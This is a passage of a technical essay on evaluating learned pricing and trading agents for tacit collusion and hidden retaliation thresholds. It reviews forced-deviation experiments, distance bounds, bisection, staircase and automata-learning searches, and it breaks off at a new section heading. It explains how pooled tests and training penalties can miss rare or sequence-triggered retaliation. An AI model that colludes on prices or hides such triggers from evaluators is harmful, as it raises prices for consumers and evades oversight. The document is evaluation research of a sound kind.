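*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used forced deviations to test why its pricing agents kept prices high. The threat of retaliation might have deterred each agent from undercutting the other, or neither agent might have learned that undercutting was profitable. Later tests mostly follow the same design.

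### The original experiment

Two firms sell similar products, and the cheaper one attracts more buyers. Each firm's agent is a Q-learner that chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price of about 1.47 to slightly above the monopoly price of 1.92. Each agent remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so its policy is a table with one price for each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs. Training stopped once neither agent's table had changed for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000 such sessions, the agents earned on average 85 per cent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring over competitive pricing.

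The researchers then forced one agent to charge whatever price would earn it the most in that single period. Afterwards it went back to its learned policy. On average the other agent cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases the deviator earned less than if it had never deviated, and the average loss was 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits.

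They also tried every smaller and larger cut that the price list allowed. These are some of the results for agents that had settled on a price of 1.78:

| Forced price | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the forced cut | 20% | 15% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| Other agent's cut in the next period | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Share of cases where the deviation lost money | 99% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

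The smallest possible cut drew the same response as one ten times its size. The price the agents had settled on mattered more. Agents at 1.66 responded with cuts of 8 or 9 per cent, and those at 1.97 with cuts of 17 to 21 per cent. These are averages over sessions, and individual policies varied widely. But even the smallest cut lost money in 98 per cent of cases, so few of these agents can have had an allowance close to the pricing agent's 15. Economists dispute whether the response is punishment, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that prices dropped and returned in the same way after forced rises as after forced cuts.

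An evaluator could read all 225 entries of a policy this small. Agents that use neural networks have no such table, so the experiment is much more useful for them. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained 100 pairs of neural-network agents in the same market, with a continuous range of prices instead of 15. After 50,000 periods, 36 per cent of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

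Frick also mapped one run in detail, and in that run the size of the deviation did matter. After a small deviation, the two agents gradually returned to their high price. After a larger one, they settled near the competitive price and stayed there. This is a learned retaliation threshold, and it fits the conjecture that a network extends its tolerance to similar prices. But it is only one run. Frick describes the others as broadly similar, but some have a single resting point, so the agents have no lower price at which to get stuck.

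### The procedure in order

The evaluator begins by freezing both policies. An agent that keeps learning changes slightly after every trial, and a series of forced price cuts could teach it to respond in a new way. Many policies also choose their actions partly at random. Frick removed this randomness by having the agents play their average price, while Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, had them play their top-ranked price. Removing the randomness makes a run repeatable, but if the deployed agent chooses at random, the evaluator has tested a slightly different policy.

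Next, play has to settle. Frick allowed 50 periods for this. Arslan and colleagues allowed 40 rounds from each of four starting histories, since a pair can settle at different prices depending on where it began. Some pairs never settle but cycle among a few prices. For these, Calvano and colleagues forced a deviation at every point of the cycle and averaged the results. An evaluator of the pricing agent who skipped this step might begin in the middle of an old price war and mistake its end for forgiveness.

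The evaluator then copies the whole situation, including both agents' histories, and forces the deviation in only one copy. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), which mostly tests language models, also gives both copies the same random draws, which removes a lot of noise. If an agent's quotes vary with a standard deviation of 5, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of about 7 before anyone deviates. Two copies with the same draws are identical until the deviation. Tran and Yu check this by comparing two copies with no deviation in either. They also run the test on agents they have told to punish, to make sure it detects them.

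The evaluator now overrides one agent's action for one round. Calvano and colleagues and Frick mainly used the price cut that would earn the most in that round. This is sensible for testing whether high prices can last, and Frick found that no other single cut did better for the deviator on average. But it is an arbitrary choice for finding a threshold. If the most profitable cut against the pricing agent happened to be 12, the evaluator would see no retaliation. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their best-response test has the same gap and would miss an agent that punishes only large or persistent deviations.

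The deviator's behavior after the forced cut also affects the result. In the original experiment, the deviator went back to its learned policy. After a small forced cut, it lowered its price further as soon as it was free to, so both agents contributed to the price war. That design is right for testing whether the pair's arrangement is stable. An evaluator who wants to know one agent's rule should instead script the deviator to return to 100 and stay there.

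The evaluator should also confirm that the agent could see the deviation. The agents that Arslan and colleagues studied sorted their rival's price into four bands. From 43 per cent of the starting points, the forced cut left that price in the same band. The agent had no way to respond in those trials, so a response of zero is not evidence of tolerance.

The response in each round is the difference between the agent's actions in the two copies. If the evaluator forces a cut of 20 on the pricing agent's rival, the difference is 40 in each of the next ten rounds and zero after that, so the response totals 400 and lasts ten rounds. Part of such a response can be ordinary competition, because a firm that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price when a rival undercuts it. Arslan and colleagues estimate that ordinary competition accounts for a third to a half of the raw response in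 trials where the agent could see the cut.

Measuring the deviator's loss takes a third run, in which the rival deviates but the agent repeats its actions from the undisturbed copy. Suppose a single cut of 20 gains the rival 30, and that a price war costs it 10 a round, discounted at 0.9 as before:

| Run | Agent's quotes | Rival's profit compared with no deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No deviation | 100 throughout | 0 |
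| Deviation without a response | 100 throughout | +30 |
| Deviation with a response | 60 for ten rounds, then 100 | −29 |

The response reduced the rival's profit by 59, the gap between the last two rows. It was retaliation because this figure is above zero, and it was enough to deter because the figure is above the 30 that the rival gained by deviating. Comparing only the first and third runs shows a loss of 29, but a badly chosen deviation could lose that much with no response. The 3 to 4 per cent loss that Calvano and colleagues report also combines the effects of the deviation and the response. The difference between the agent's own profit in the second and third runs is the cost of punishing.

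### A complete test in a trading game

Koulouris and Campajola measured all of these quantities in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (October 2026). Two agents each have to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price, partly for that step only and partly for good, so heavy early selling by one agent hurts the other. An agent's cost is what it would have received by selling everything at the starting price, minus what it actually receives. In the cooperative benchmark, both agents sell 10 units a step. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own plan. Both agents sell faster at the start and have higher costs in this equilibrium than in the cooperative benchmark.

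Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts a neural network's choices in small steps. Each agent could see the price history and its own trades but not the other agent's. They trained each pair for 40,000 episodes, each a complete sale, and then froze the agents. All ten pairs had costs below the competitive benchmark but above the cooperative one, and had learned to hold back on selling in the opening steps.

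To find a deviation worth testing, the researchers averaged the selling schedules of all twenty agents into one fixed schedule and trained a new agent against it. The schedule couldn't respond to the new agent's trades, as even a frozen agent could have, so the new agent was free to learn whatever exploited it. In all ten training runs, the new agent found a cheaper way to sell. The average of these ten plans was also cheaper, and the researchers used its first trade as the forced deviation.

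They then went back to the original pairs. One agent made that first trade and afterwards followed its own policy, while the other could notice only the effect on the price. The second agent sold more than usual in steps 2 to 5 and less later on. This pushed the price down while the deviator still had most of its stock to sell. The comparison uses three costs, all of them the deviator's:

G = cost without a deviation − cost when it deviates and the other agent keeps to its usual schedule

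H = cost when it deviates and the other agent responds − cost when it deviates and the other agent keeps to its usual schedule

G is the gain from deviating unpunished, and H is the loss that the response causes. G was positive and H was larger than G in all 10,000 paired cases (ten pairs, two choices of deviator, and 500 episodes for each combination).

That count makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The random movement of the price was set almost to zero and the agents acted deterministically, so the 500 episodes are nearly copies of one another. A fairer count would be twenty out of twenty, from ten independently trained pairs, which is still unanimous.

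The lack of noise also matters because it left the deviation as the only possible cause of the price movement. The responding agent reacted by changing its sales by only hundredths of a unit a step. In a real market, it would have the same difficulty as Green and Porter's cartel in telling a deviation from other causes of a price change. Koulouris and Campajola leave stronger noise to future work.

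The punisher lost almost nothing on average by responding instead of keeping to its usual schedule, whereas in Green and Porter's price wars every firm loses. The researchers also sampled thousands of similar schedules and found some that would have earned the punisher more while hurting the deviator less. They treat this as a sign of punishment, because an agent acting only in its own interest should have preferred one of those. I find this less persuasive than the comparison of G and H, because the agent may not have learned its best reply to an unusual opening. Calvano and colleagues' agents very rarely played optimally in every off-path situation.

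Koulouris and Campajola also calculated how much of its selling the punisher would have to move between time steps to cancel the deviator's gain, and found that it had moved more than that in every run. This check adds little, because the requirement follows from the same price equations as the costs. Any response whose average H is at least as large as the average G will pass.

They also searched the training records for episodes in which an agent happened to make a first trade within 0.01 units of the same size. These episodes became more common until around episode 18,000, then declined. The number in which the other agent then sold more than usual rose and fell similarly. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that the agents tried the deviation, were punished for it and gave it up.

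The same rise and fall in deviations could also occur without any punishment. PPO agents explore by adding randomness to their actions, and here the randomness shrank on a fixed schedule over the first 30,000 episodes. Suppose an agent's usual first trade differs from the deviation by x. When the randomness is very wide, the agent seldom makes any particular trade. As the standard deviation shrinks, the deviation becomes more likely until the standard deviation equals x, and then less likely. Evaluators could check this by counting trades at the same distance on the other side of the usual one. If those rose and fell in the same way, deterrence would not be needed to explain the pattern.

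Whatever the cause, the frozen agents still punished a deviation that had become less common in their own play.

### How much a punisher's behaviour must change

An agent that punishes deviations must behave differently after them. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) work out how large that difference has to be, starting from the simple penal code that the economist Dilip Abreu described in 1988.

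A simple penal code for two players consists of one normal path and two punishment paths, one for each player, where a path is a complete sequence of both players' moves. Both follow the normal path until exactly one of them departs from it, then switch at once to that player's punishment path. A player who departs from either punishment path starts its own punishment from the beginning. If both depart in the same round, nothing changes. The arrangement counts as a penal code only if neither player could ever gain by departing, even during a punishment. Two sufficiently patient grim-trigger players satisfy this definition, with mutual cooperation as the normal path and permanent mutual defection as both punishment paths.

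The test compares an agent's moves after its partner deviated with its moves after its partner complied. The difference is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If an agent cooperates 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 30 per cent of the time after defection, the distance is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. The distance ranges from 0, when behaviour is identical in both cases, to 1, when the two cases have no moves in common.

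Sivachandran and Paleja prove that an agent carrying out a simple penal code must have a distance of at least

(1 − δ) × Δ / (r_max − r_min).

Here δ is the discount factor, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest payoffs possible in one round. Δ is how much the deviator loses by being punished, which is its value from staying on the normal path minus its value from the punishment path.

The proof uses a deviator who keeps cooperating while the agent punishes it. This deviator does no better than one who follows the punishment path, because that path is already the best reply. So it loses at least Δ, and the whole loss comes from the change in the agent's moves. In a single round, a change of a given distance can alter the expected payoff by at most that distance times (r_max − r_min). Summing over all later rounds with discounting divides this limit by 1 − δ. The total must be at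 least Δ, and rearranging gives the bound.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.95 and a grim trigger, the partner gets 1 a round instead of 3 after a deviation, so Δ = 2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 38. The bound is 0.05 × 38/5 = 0.38. This calculation discounts both values to the round of the deviation. Discounting them to the following round, as the proof does, gives 0.40.

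The actual distance for a grim trigger is 1, well above the bound. The bound is smaller for milder punishments. A penalty just large enough to deter reduces the deviator's payoff by 2, the same as its one-round gain, and the bound is then 0.02. A measured distance of 0.1 would therefore rule out a grim trigger but not a gentler punisher. A large distance doesn't prove punishment either, since an agent that rewarded deviations would also behave differently after them.

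Sivachandran and Paleja then used the distance in training. Their method, CURB, subtracts a multiple of it from each agent's reward and also trains the agents on invented experiences in which they undercut and nobody retaliates. In the 15-price market, ordinary Q-learners' profits averaged 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit. CURB with a penalty weight of 0.2 reduced the average to 0.003. The penalty alone achieved only part of the reduction, because agents that ignore each other can still both charge a high price. The invented experiences alone had almost no effect. When the researchers trained agents with the penalty alone, at a weight of 0.5, and then forced one to cut its price, the other no longer responded.

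### Why pooled results can hide a threshold

The bound does not apply to an agent with a retaliation threshold. In a simple penal code, any deviation by one player, however small, triggers the punishment. The pricing agent ignores cuts of up to 15, so if such cuts are profitable, both sides quoting 100 is not an equilibrium.

The consequences for the test are easy to work out. Let C be the agent's distribution of quotes after no cut or a tolerated one, and let D be its distribution after a cut beyond the threshold. If a fraction q of the tested cuts are beyond the threshold, the evaluator who pools all the cuts sees

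P = (1 − q)C + qD.

Subtracting C gives P − C = q(D − C), so the distance between P and C is q times the distance between D and C. Since the second distance is at most 1, the first is at most q, however severe the retaliation is.

For the pricing agent, which quotes exactly 100 or exactly 60, the pooled distance equals q:

| Whole-number cuts tested | Share above 15 | Pooled distance | Largest distance at any one size |
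|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 20 | 25% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 to 40 | 62.5% | 0.625 | 1 |

The agent is the same in every row. In the middle row, an evaluator who expected a punisher to score at least 0.38 would clear an agent that starts a ten-round price war after a quarter of the cuts. If the evaluator compared the agent's responses to each size of cut separately, the punishment would be immediately visible.

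Sivachandran and Paleja allow for some mislabelled rounds, but not enough to solve this problem. If at most a share α of the rounds in each group is mislabelled, their bound falls by 2α, and it holds only while α is less than half the original bound. Tolerated cuts are in effect mislabelled, because the evaluator calls them deviations and the agent treats them as normal play. With a bound of 0.38, less than 19 per cent of the tested cuts could be tolerated ones, so more than 81 per cent would have to exceed a threshold that the evaluator doesn't yet know. Testing only very large cuts might achieve that, but it wouldn't locate the threshold.

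Testing each deviation size separately leaves fewer trials per comparison, so when the agent acts at random, chance differences look like responses. Suppose an agent quotes 99 or 100 with equal probability whatever its rival does. The true distance between its behavior with and without a deviation is 0, but the measured distance averages about 0.18 with ten independent trials on each side and about 0.06 with a hundred. Evaluators can estimate how much distance to expect from chance by comparing two sets of trials without any deviation. For a frozen agent that acts deterministically, one trial per size is enough.

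Pooling over time causes a similar problem in ordinary logs. A rival might cut its price by 20 once every twenty rounds and quote 100 otherwise. Each cut starts a ten-round price war, but only the first round of the war comes directly after the cut. The other nine follow rounds in which the rival quoted 100, so a test that looks back one round counts them as normal play. Of the nineteen rounds in each cycle that follow a quote of 100, the agent quotes 60 in nine. The measured distance therefore drops from 1 to 10/19, or about 0.53, even though the agent punished every cut. A matched copy avoids this problem because it contains no price war.

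The same arithmetic raises a doubt about CURB. Its penalty uses a pooled distance that splits the rival's last 500 prices at their median and treats everything below as a deviation. Retaliation that only rare, very large cuts set off would add little to that distance, so the agent would incur little penalty for it in training. The method could then remove the retaliation that ordinary tests find and leave the rarer kind in place. This is a conjecture that Sivachandran and Paleja's results neither confirm nor contradict, because their reported forced-deviation check doesn't vary the size of the cut.

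## Finding the size and kind of deviation that sets retaliation off

A forced-deviation test at one size gives one point on the agent's response curve, which plots the strength of its retaliation against the size of the deviation. The pricing agent's curve is a step, with a total response of 0 for any cut up to 15 and 400 for any larger cut. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners had an almost flat curve, while the fines in Tang and colleagues' games jump at a cut-off and keep rising. An evaluator doesn't know the shape in advance, but every shortcut for finding a threshold assumes something about it.

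### Bisection and its assumptions

Suppose the rival can cut by any whole number from 0 to 64, and the evaluator has checked that a cut of 64 brings retaliation. The smallest cut that triggers the agent is then one of 64 numbers. Probing the middle of the remaining range halves the candidates each time:

| Probe | Cut | Retaliation | Smallest triggering cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Yes | 1 to 32 |
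| 2 | 16 | Yes | 1 to 16 |
| 3 | 8 | No | 9 to 16 |
| 4 | 12 | No | 13 to 16 |
| 5 | 14 | No | 15 or 16 |
| 6 | 15 | No | 16 |

Six probes are enough because 2⁶ = 64, and one more would locate the threshold to the nearest half unit. Without the check at 64, an agent that never retaliates would give six negative results, and the evaluator would wrongly report a trigger at 64.

Bisection also assumes that every cut larger than a triggering one triggers too. If the agent had also learned to retaliate against cuts of 5, 6 and 7, bisection would miss this, because none of its six probes falls in that range. If the agent treated any quote below 60 as a typing error and ignored it, the check at 64 would come back negative and the evaluator might stop there. A coarse grid of probes, followed by bisection wherever neighbouring probes give different results, catches more, though a grid of every fourth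 cut would still miss the retaliation at 5, 6 and 7. With a frozen agent in a fast simulator, the evaluator should just test all 64 cuts. Bisection's assumptions are worth accepting when runs take a lot of time or money, or when size is only one of several things to vary.

A single curve also covers only cuts made from the agents' usual prices. Frick's map of one pair of neural-network agents covers the whole range, including cuts made while prices are already disturbed, because it starts the frozen pair from many combinations of prices and follows each path to its end. To find the threshold for a single cut on such a map, an evaluator starts at the pair's usual high price, lowers one agent's price and looks for the point where the pair ends up at different prices. Measuring a response in one round would be risky with these agents, since about half the sessions alternated between two slightly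 different sets of prices for a while after a deviation.

### Agents that retaliate only some of the time

Bisection never goes back to a half it has discarded, so one misleading response makes the final estimate wrong. Suppose the pricing agent starts a price war in response to a cut above 15 only 80 per cent of the time, and never in response to a cut of 15 or less. The search succeeds only if the agent retaliates at both 32 and 16, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. Running each probe three times and counting any retaliation as a yes raises that to 98 per cent and takes 18 runs in total. The three runs need different random draws, since identical draws would produce the same response each time.

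Repeating runs works less well when the probability of retaliation rises gradually with the size of the cut. The pricing agent that misjudges its rival's cuts, with an error of standard deviation 5 and a threshold of 15, retaliates against a real cut of 15 in 50 per cent of runs and against one of 16 in 58 per cent. An evaluator would need about a hundred runs at 16 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing retaliation in most of them. Since the agent's behaviour has no sharp threshold, it makes sense to report the cut that triggers retaliation with a stated probability.

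A staircase procedure needs few runs to find the price cut that triggers retaliation half the time. The evaluator lowers the cut by a fixed step after each retaliation and raises it after each run without one, so the cuts move towards that size and then stay near it. The estimate is the average of the cuts at which the direction changed. Hearing tests use the same method to find the quietest sound a person can detect. If the evaluator raises the cut only after two runs in a row without retaliation, the staircase settles where (1 − p)² = 0.5, which gives a retaliation probability p of about 29 per cent. For this agent that is a cut of about 12.3, which is more useful than the 50 per cent point to anyone who wants to avoid a price war.

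Like bisection, staircases rely on larger cuts being more likely to trigger the agent. They also fail if the probability of retaliation never reaches the target. Against an agent that retaliates at most one time in five, the basic staircase climbs to the largest cut allowed and mostly stays there. An evaluator who sees this should choose a few sizes and test each many times. If retaliation is much rarer, the evaluator needs methods designed to estimate small probabilities.

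### Why each probe needs a fresh copy

Suppose an evaluator runs the six-probe search on one live agent that has the same threshold of 15 but never ends a price war. The first cut, of 32, starts the war, and the agent is still quoting 60 at every later probe. The evaluator therefore records retaliation at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and concludes that a cut of 1 is enough to trigger it. If a live agent instead tolerates exactly one cut of any size, an evaluator who works upwards from 1 will see it retaliate at the second cut, of 2, and report a size threshold that does not exist.

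A fresh copy prevents both mistakes if it restores everything that earlier probes could have changed. That includes the history of play and can include records outside the policy, such as a database of notes about rivals.

In 1956, Edward Moore studied this problem for machines that an experimenter can examine only by feeding in inputs and watching outputs. He distinguished experiments on one machine from experiments on several copies that start in the same state. In some machines, every pair of states behaves differently under some input, yet no experiment on a single copy can reveal the starting state, because an input that tests one possibility destroys the evidence about another. Moore also showed that, even with copies, for any machine and any finite set of experiments, some different machine would have given the same results. An evaluator can therefore identify an agent only by assuming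 something about it, such as a maximum number of states.

Evaluators can't copy some agents, such as a competitor's live service, but they can use a homing sequence instead, which is a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has ended in. Rivest and Schapire showed that a known homing sequence can stand in for a reset, as described in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997). For the pricing agent, ten rounds without a cut work as a homing sequence, since any price war will have ended by then. If the agent kept a running total of past cuts, the evaluator still wouldn't know that total after the ten rounds. If the agent reset its total to zero after a war, the evaluator could instead make one cut big enough to start a war whatever the total was, then wait for the war to end.

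Homing can work on fairly large machines. *Using Adaptive Sequences for Learning Non-Resettable FSMs* (2019) describes a method that bases its inputs on earlier outputs, scales to hundreds of states and is competitive with methods that assume a reset. But a homing sequence only identifies the machine's current state. If the agent has begun a permanent price war, the evaluator will find that out but won't be able to undo it.

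### Deviations that add up

Suppose the agent adds up its rival's cuts and starts a price war once the total passes 15, as it would after four cuts of 4 in a row. Bisection with single cuts on fresh copies gives exactly the same six answers for this agent as for the original. So does an agent whose total fades, halving each round before it adds the new cut. To separate the three, the evaluator repeats a cut every round and counts how many it takes:

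| Size of each cut | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each cut by itself | Never | Never | Never | Never | 1 |
| Keeps a running total | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Keeps a total that halves each round | Never | Never | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The debit in amTFT works like the middle row. Each entry takes one run, because the evaluator can keep cutting until the agent responds. An entry of "never" covers only the length of that run, so the run should last at least as long as the agent's planned deployment. Spacing the cuts out also helps tell a running total from a fading one, because two cuts of 8 with fifty quiet rounds between them will trigger only the running total.

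In a small test, Frick took single price cuts that had lost money for the deviator and had the deviator repeat them for five periods. Of these cuts, 83 per cent still lost money, and the rest gained only hundredths of a per cent. This suggests that the punishment was mostly still enough to make repeated cuts unprofitable. The test doesn't show whether repetition also provokes retaliation from agents that tolerate a single cut, because Frick repeated only cuts that were already unprofitable.

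An agent may also respond to an average over the whole relationship. Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, study a game called contract, in which a player earns 1 only when both sides sign. One opponent they consider signs only while the share of rounds in which both have signed is below a hidden limit. The player can find the limit by a form of bisection without resetting anything. It records the highest share at which the opponent signed and the lowest at which it refused, and predicts that the opponent will sign whenever the current share is below the midpoint of the two. Each wrong prediction at least halves the gap between them.

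After N rounds the two shares are fractions with denominators of at most N, so they must differ by more than 1/N². Because the gap can't halve below that limit, the player makes fewer than 2 log₂ N mistakes, or about 20 in the first thousand rounds. The method works on a live opponent because the share can fall as well as rise, so no probe does permanent damage. It would fail against an opponent whose first refusal was permanent.

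### Triggers that are sequences

The order of the rival's moves can matter as well as their total. With 15 price levels, there are 15⁴ = 50,625 possible four-round sequences. If each run takes a millisecond, testing them all takes under a minute. Each extra round multiplies the number of sequences by 15, so testing all eight-round sequences would take about a month. The evaluator could overlap the four-round sequences to fit them all into one run of 50,628 rounds, but the first retaliation might distort the results for every sequence after it.

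Assumptions about the agent can greatly reduce the number of price sequences to test. If the order of the four prices doesn't matter, there are 3,060 combinations. If the price levels are evenly spaced and only the total of the four prices matters, there are 57 totals to test. The evaluator can check whether order matters by shuffling a sequence that triggers retaliation and seeing whether it still does. Shuffling sequences that don't trigger retaliation gives weaker evidence, since an agent that retaliates only against one particular order will ignore nearly all the others.

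Computer scientists have worked out how hard such triggers are to find in finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state has an action, and the partner's move determines the next state. The pricing agent needs eleven states, one for normal pricing and one for each of the ten rounds of the price war. The version with a running total needs 26 if cuts are whole numbers, because normal pricing then takes 16 states, one for each total from 0 to 15.

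Dana Angluin's algorithm L* learns any such machine exactly, and the number of questions it needs grows only moderately with the number of states. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define its two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner picks a sequence of inputs and finds out how the machine classifies it. An evaluator can do the same by playing the sequence against a fresh copy of the agent. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model, and a teacher confirms it or supplies a sequence on which it is wrong. Evaluators have no such teacher, so they can only compare the model with the agent on more sequences, and agreement on those doesn't prove that the model is complete.

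This gap is serious because some machines, called combination locks, give the same output until the learner enters one particular sequence. Ron and Rubinfeld cite Angluin's 1981 proof that any method that only feeds in inputs needs exponentially many steps to learn some of these machines, even if it can reset them. Fresh copies therefore solve the problem of permanent punishment but not that of hidden sequences.

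Ron and Rubinfeld's condition, a small cover time, rules out combination locks. The cover time is the number of random moves needed to have at least an even chance of visiting every state, whichever state the machine starts in. If it is small, a learner can identify the machine efficiently without a reset, even if some of the outputs it sees are wrong. But the learner has to know an upper limit on the cover time beforehand, and it can't work one out efficiently, because a combination lock looks just like a machine with a single state. An evaluator who has seen only tolerance has the same problem.

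A grim trigger has no finite cover time, because no sequence of moves leads from punishment back to cooperation. A reset removes this difficulty, because Ron and Rubinfeld's procedure then needs only one random walk from the starting state that passes through every state, followed by further walks from the same start. Freund and colleagues extended the efficient result for learning without a reset to machines that choose their actions at random. If chance also determines the next state, as in an agent that ends its price war at a random moment, even planning near-optimal play against a fully known machine is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

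### Opponents that never forgive

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call a strategy "vengeful" if it may punish a player forever for an early move. No single way of playing can be best against all vengeful strategies, because the move that provokes punishment from one opponent may be the move that another requires. Gilboa and Samet had avoided this problem by considering only finite automata in which every state can be reached from every other. Fortnow and Whang kept the vengeful automata but gave the player a grace period, comparing it only with strategies that made the same opening moves. They proved that, by this standard, one strategy eventually does as well as possible against every finite automaton.

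That strategy can take exponentially many rounds. To prove that no strategy avoids this in the prisoner's dilemma, Fortnow and Whang built an opponent that defects until the player makes a particular sequence of moves. It then cooperates for as long as the player defects, so a player who knows the sequence can get the game's highest payoff in every later round. For a sequence of 20 moves, this opponent needs only 21 states. But any search method will leave some 20-move sequence untried in its first 2²⁰ rounds, or about a million.

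In matching pennies, by contrast, a polynomial number of rounds is enough. One player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the other, so it wins any round in which it predicts the other's move. The opponent has no way to reward or punish earlier moves, and the player corrects its model after every loss. An evaluator may therefore predict an agent's ordinary quotes easily but still struggle to find its hidden responses.

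A hidden sequence of moves can also end a punishment. In *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) describe opponents with a "consensus cycle", a repeating pattern of moves that both sides follow. Any departure from the cycle leads to a chain of punishing states. In their hard example, the player can leave the chain only by making a random sequence of moves that it has to discover. A player that guesses each step of a ten-step cycle has a 99.9 per cent chance of entering the chain. An evaluator who sees an agent punish for a thousand rounds should therefore report that nothing tried so far has ended the punishment, rather than that the agent never forgives.

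Mor and colleagues also identified a class that a player can learn quickly, which contains only the simplest machine that can sustain each pair of average payoffs. There are fewer than 24Q³ such machines with Q states, or 192,000 for Q = 20, so the player can list the candidates and eliminate them. This is useful if a designer chose the simplest machine that would do the job, but there is no obvious reason why training would produce one.

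### Where exhaustive search works

For small pricing agents, the evaluator can read the whole policy instead of searching for the threshold. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) draws each trained pair of Q-learners as a response graph. Each node is a combination of the two agents' prices, and arrows show where the agents' policies lead from there. With 15 possible prices per agent, the graph has 225 nodes. A node with no arrow leading elsewhere is a sink, where prices stay until something disturbs them.

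An evaluator can get the complete response curve by starting at the sink, moving to the node for each possible price cut and following the arrows. In the graphs that Conjeaud and colleagues drew for agents with four prices that always update together, the sink had high profits. Most deviations from it led to a central node with very low profits and then back to the sink, as expected when punishment is temporary.

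The same graph also shows how the agents respond to sequences. Their next prices depend only on the current pair of prices, so 225 entries determine the response to all 50,625 four-round sequences and to any longer ones. The number of entries grows quickly with memory. An agent that remembers two rounds of both prices needs 50,625 entries, and one that remembers three needs about 11 million.

If the agents update at separate moments, a node in the graph can have two arrows, depending on which agent moves next, and the evaluator has to follow both. The agents' observations also matter. Conjeaud and colleagues trained some agents to respond to their rival's current price and others to respond to its average price since their own last update. When updates were independent, the agents responding to the current price still rewarded and punished their rivals, but those responding to the average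 hardly did.

Averaging can also prevent an agent from detecting a deviation that would otherwise trigger retaliation. If a rival undercuts the pricing agent by 40 for a fifth of the time between two updates, the average cut is only 8. An agent that receives only the average will tolerate the cut, so the evaluator has to test both the depth and the duration of cuts.

To detect punishment automatically, Conjeaud and colleagues forced random price cuts at the sinks and recorded the next 30 updates. They compared these price paths with those of untrained agents, using a measure that can match similar paths even if one unfolds more slowly. A clustering program could then pick out the trained agents wherever punishment was common. The method suits their question of how often punishment emerges, but it would not locate a threshold because it pools cuts of different sizes.

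### A test matrix

For agents too large to read in full, an evaluator can organise the search as a matrix with five dimensions:

| Dimension | Settings to try | What a change in the response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Size | All 64 cuts, or a coarse grid followed by bisection | A size threshold |
| Repetition | 1, 2, 4 and 16 cuts | A running total or a limit on the number of offences |
| Timing | After 10, 100 and 1,000 normal rounds; with cuts spaced out; for part of an update interval | Fading memory, an average over the history, or delayed observation |
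| Partner | The usual rival, a new rival, the agent itself | A rule that depends on who deviates |
| Stakes | Half, normal and double the usual sales | A threshold in profit rather than price |

The last row matters for any agent that responds to lost profit. Suppose an agent retaliates when a price cut costs it more than 30 in profit, and each unit of the cut costs it 2 at normal sales. The agent will appear to have a threshold of 15 for price cuts. When sales double, it will retaliate against any cut above 7.5.

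Testing every combination would take 64 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 11,520 runs, but testing in the right order takes far fewer. The evaluator first varies the size of a single cut by the usual rival, with sales at normal levels. In this search, the pricing agent tolerates a cut of 15 but retaliates against a cut of 16. The evaluator can then test just those two sizes in every other condition. If the agent retaliates at 15, its threshold has fallen, and if it tolerates 16, its threshold has risen. In either case, the evaluator repeats the search over sizes in that condition. For an agent that responds at random, the evaluator can instead use cuts that trigger retaliation about 15 and 85 per cent of the time, and run each test repeatedly.

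The natural second step is to vary repetition, which shows whether the agent adds up deviations. The third is to vary timing, which shows whether that total fades. Partner and stakes come next. Changing one of these four dimensions at a time gives 11 new conditions, or 22 runs, and changing two at a time gives another 44 conditions, or 88 runs. These tests would still miss an agent that retaliates only when a new rival cuts prices repeatedly while sales are high, because that takes three changes at once. The remaining 124 conditions need only 248 more runs, so an evaluator with a fast simulator should complete them.

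Testing two cuts per condition can still miss a quirk like the one at 5, 6 and 7, and the matrix doesn't cover sequences in which the cuts differ from round to round. The evaluator should use any remaining runs to test random sequences and other sizes of cut in the conditions most likely to occur in deployment, and should record every sequence tried.

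## Telling retaliation from behaviour that only resembles it

Suppose the evaluator finds that the pricing agent quotes 100 after a cut of 15 and 60 after a cut of 16. The lower quote counts as retaliation, but that label describes only its effect. There are at least four possible explanations for it, and they lead to different predictions about how the agent will treat another partner or another kind of deviation.

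### Four explanations for the same price drop

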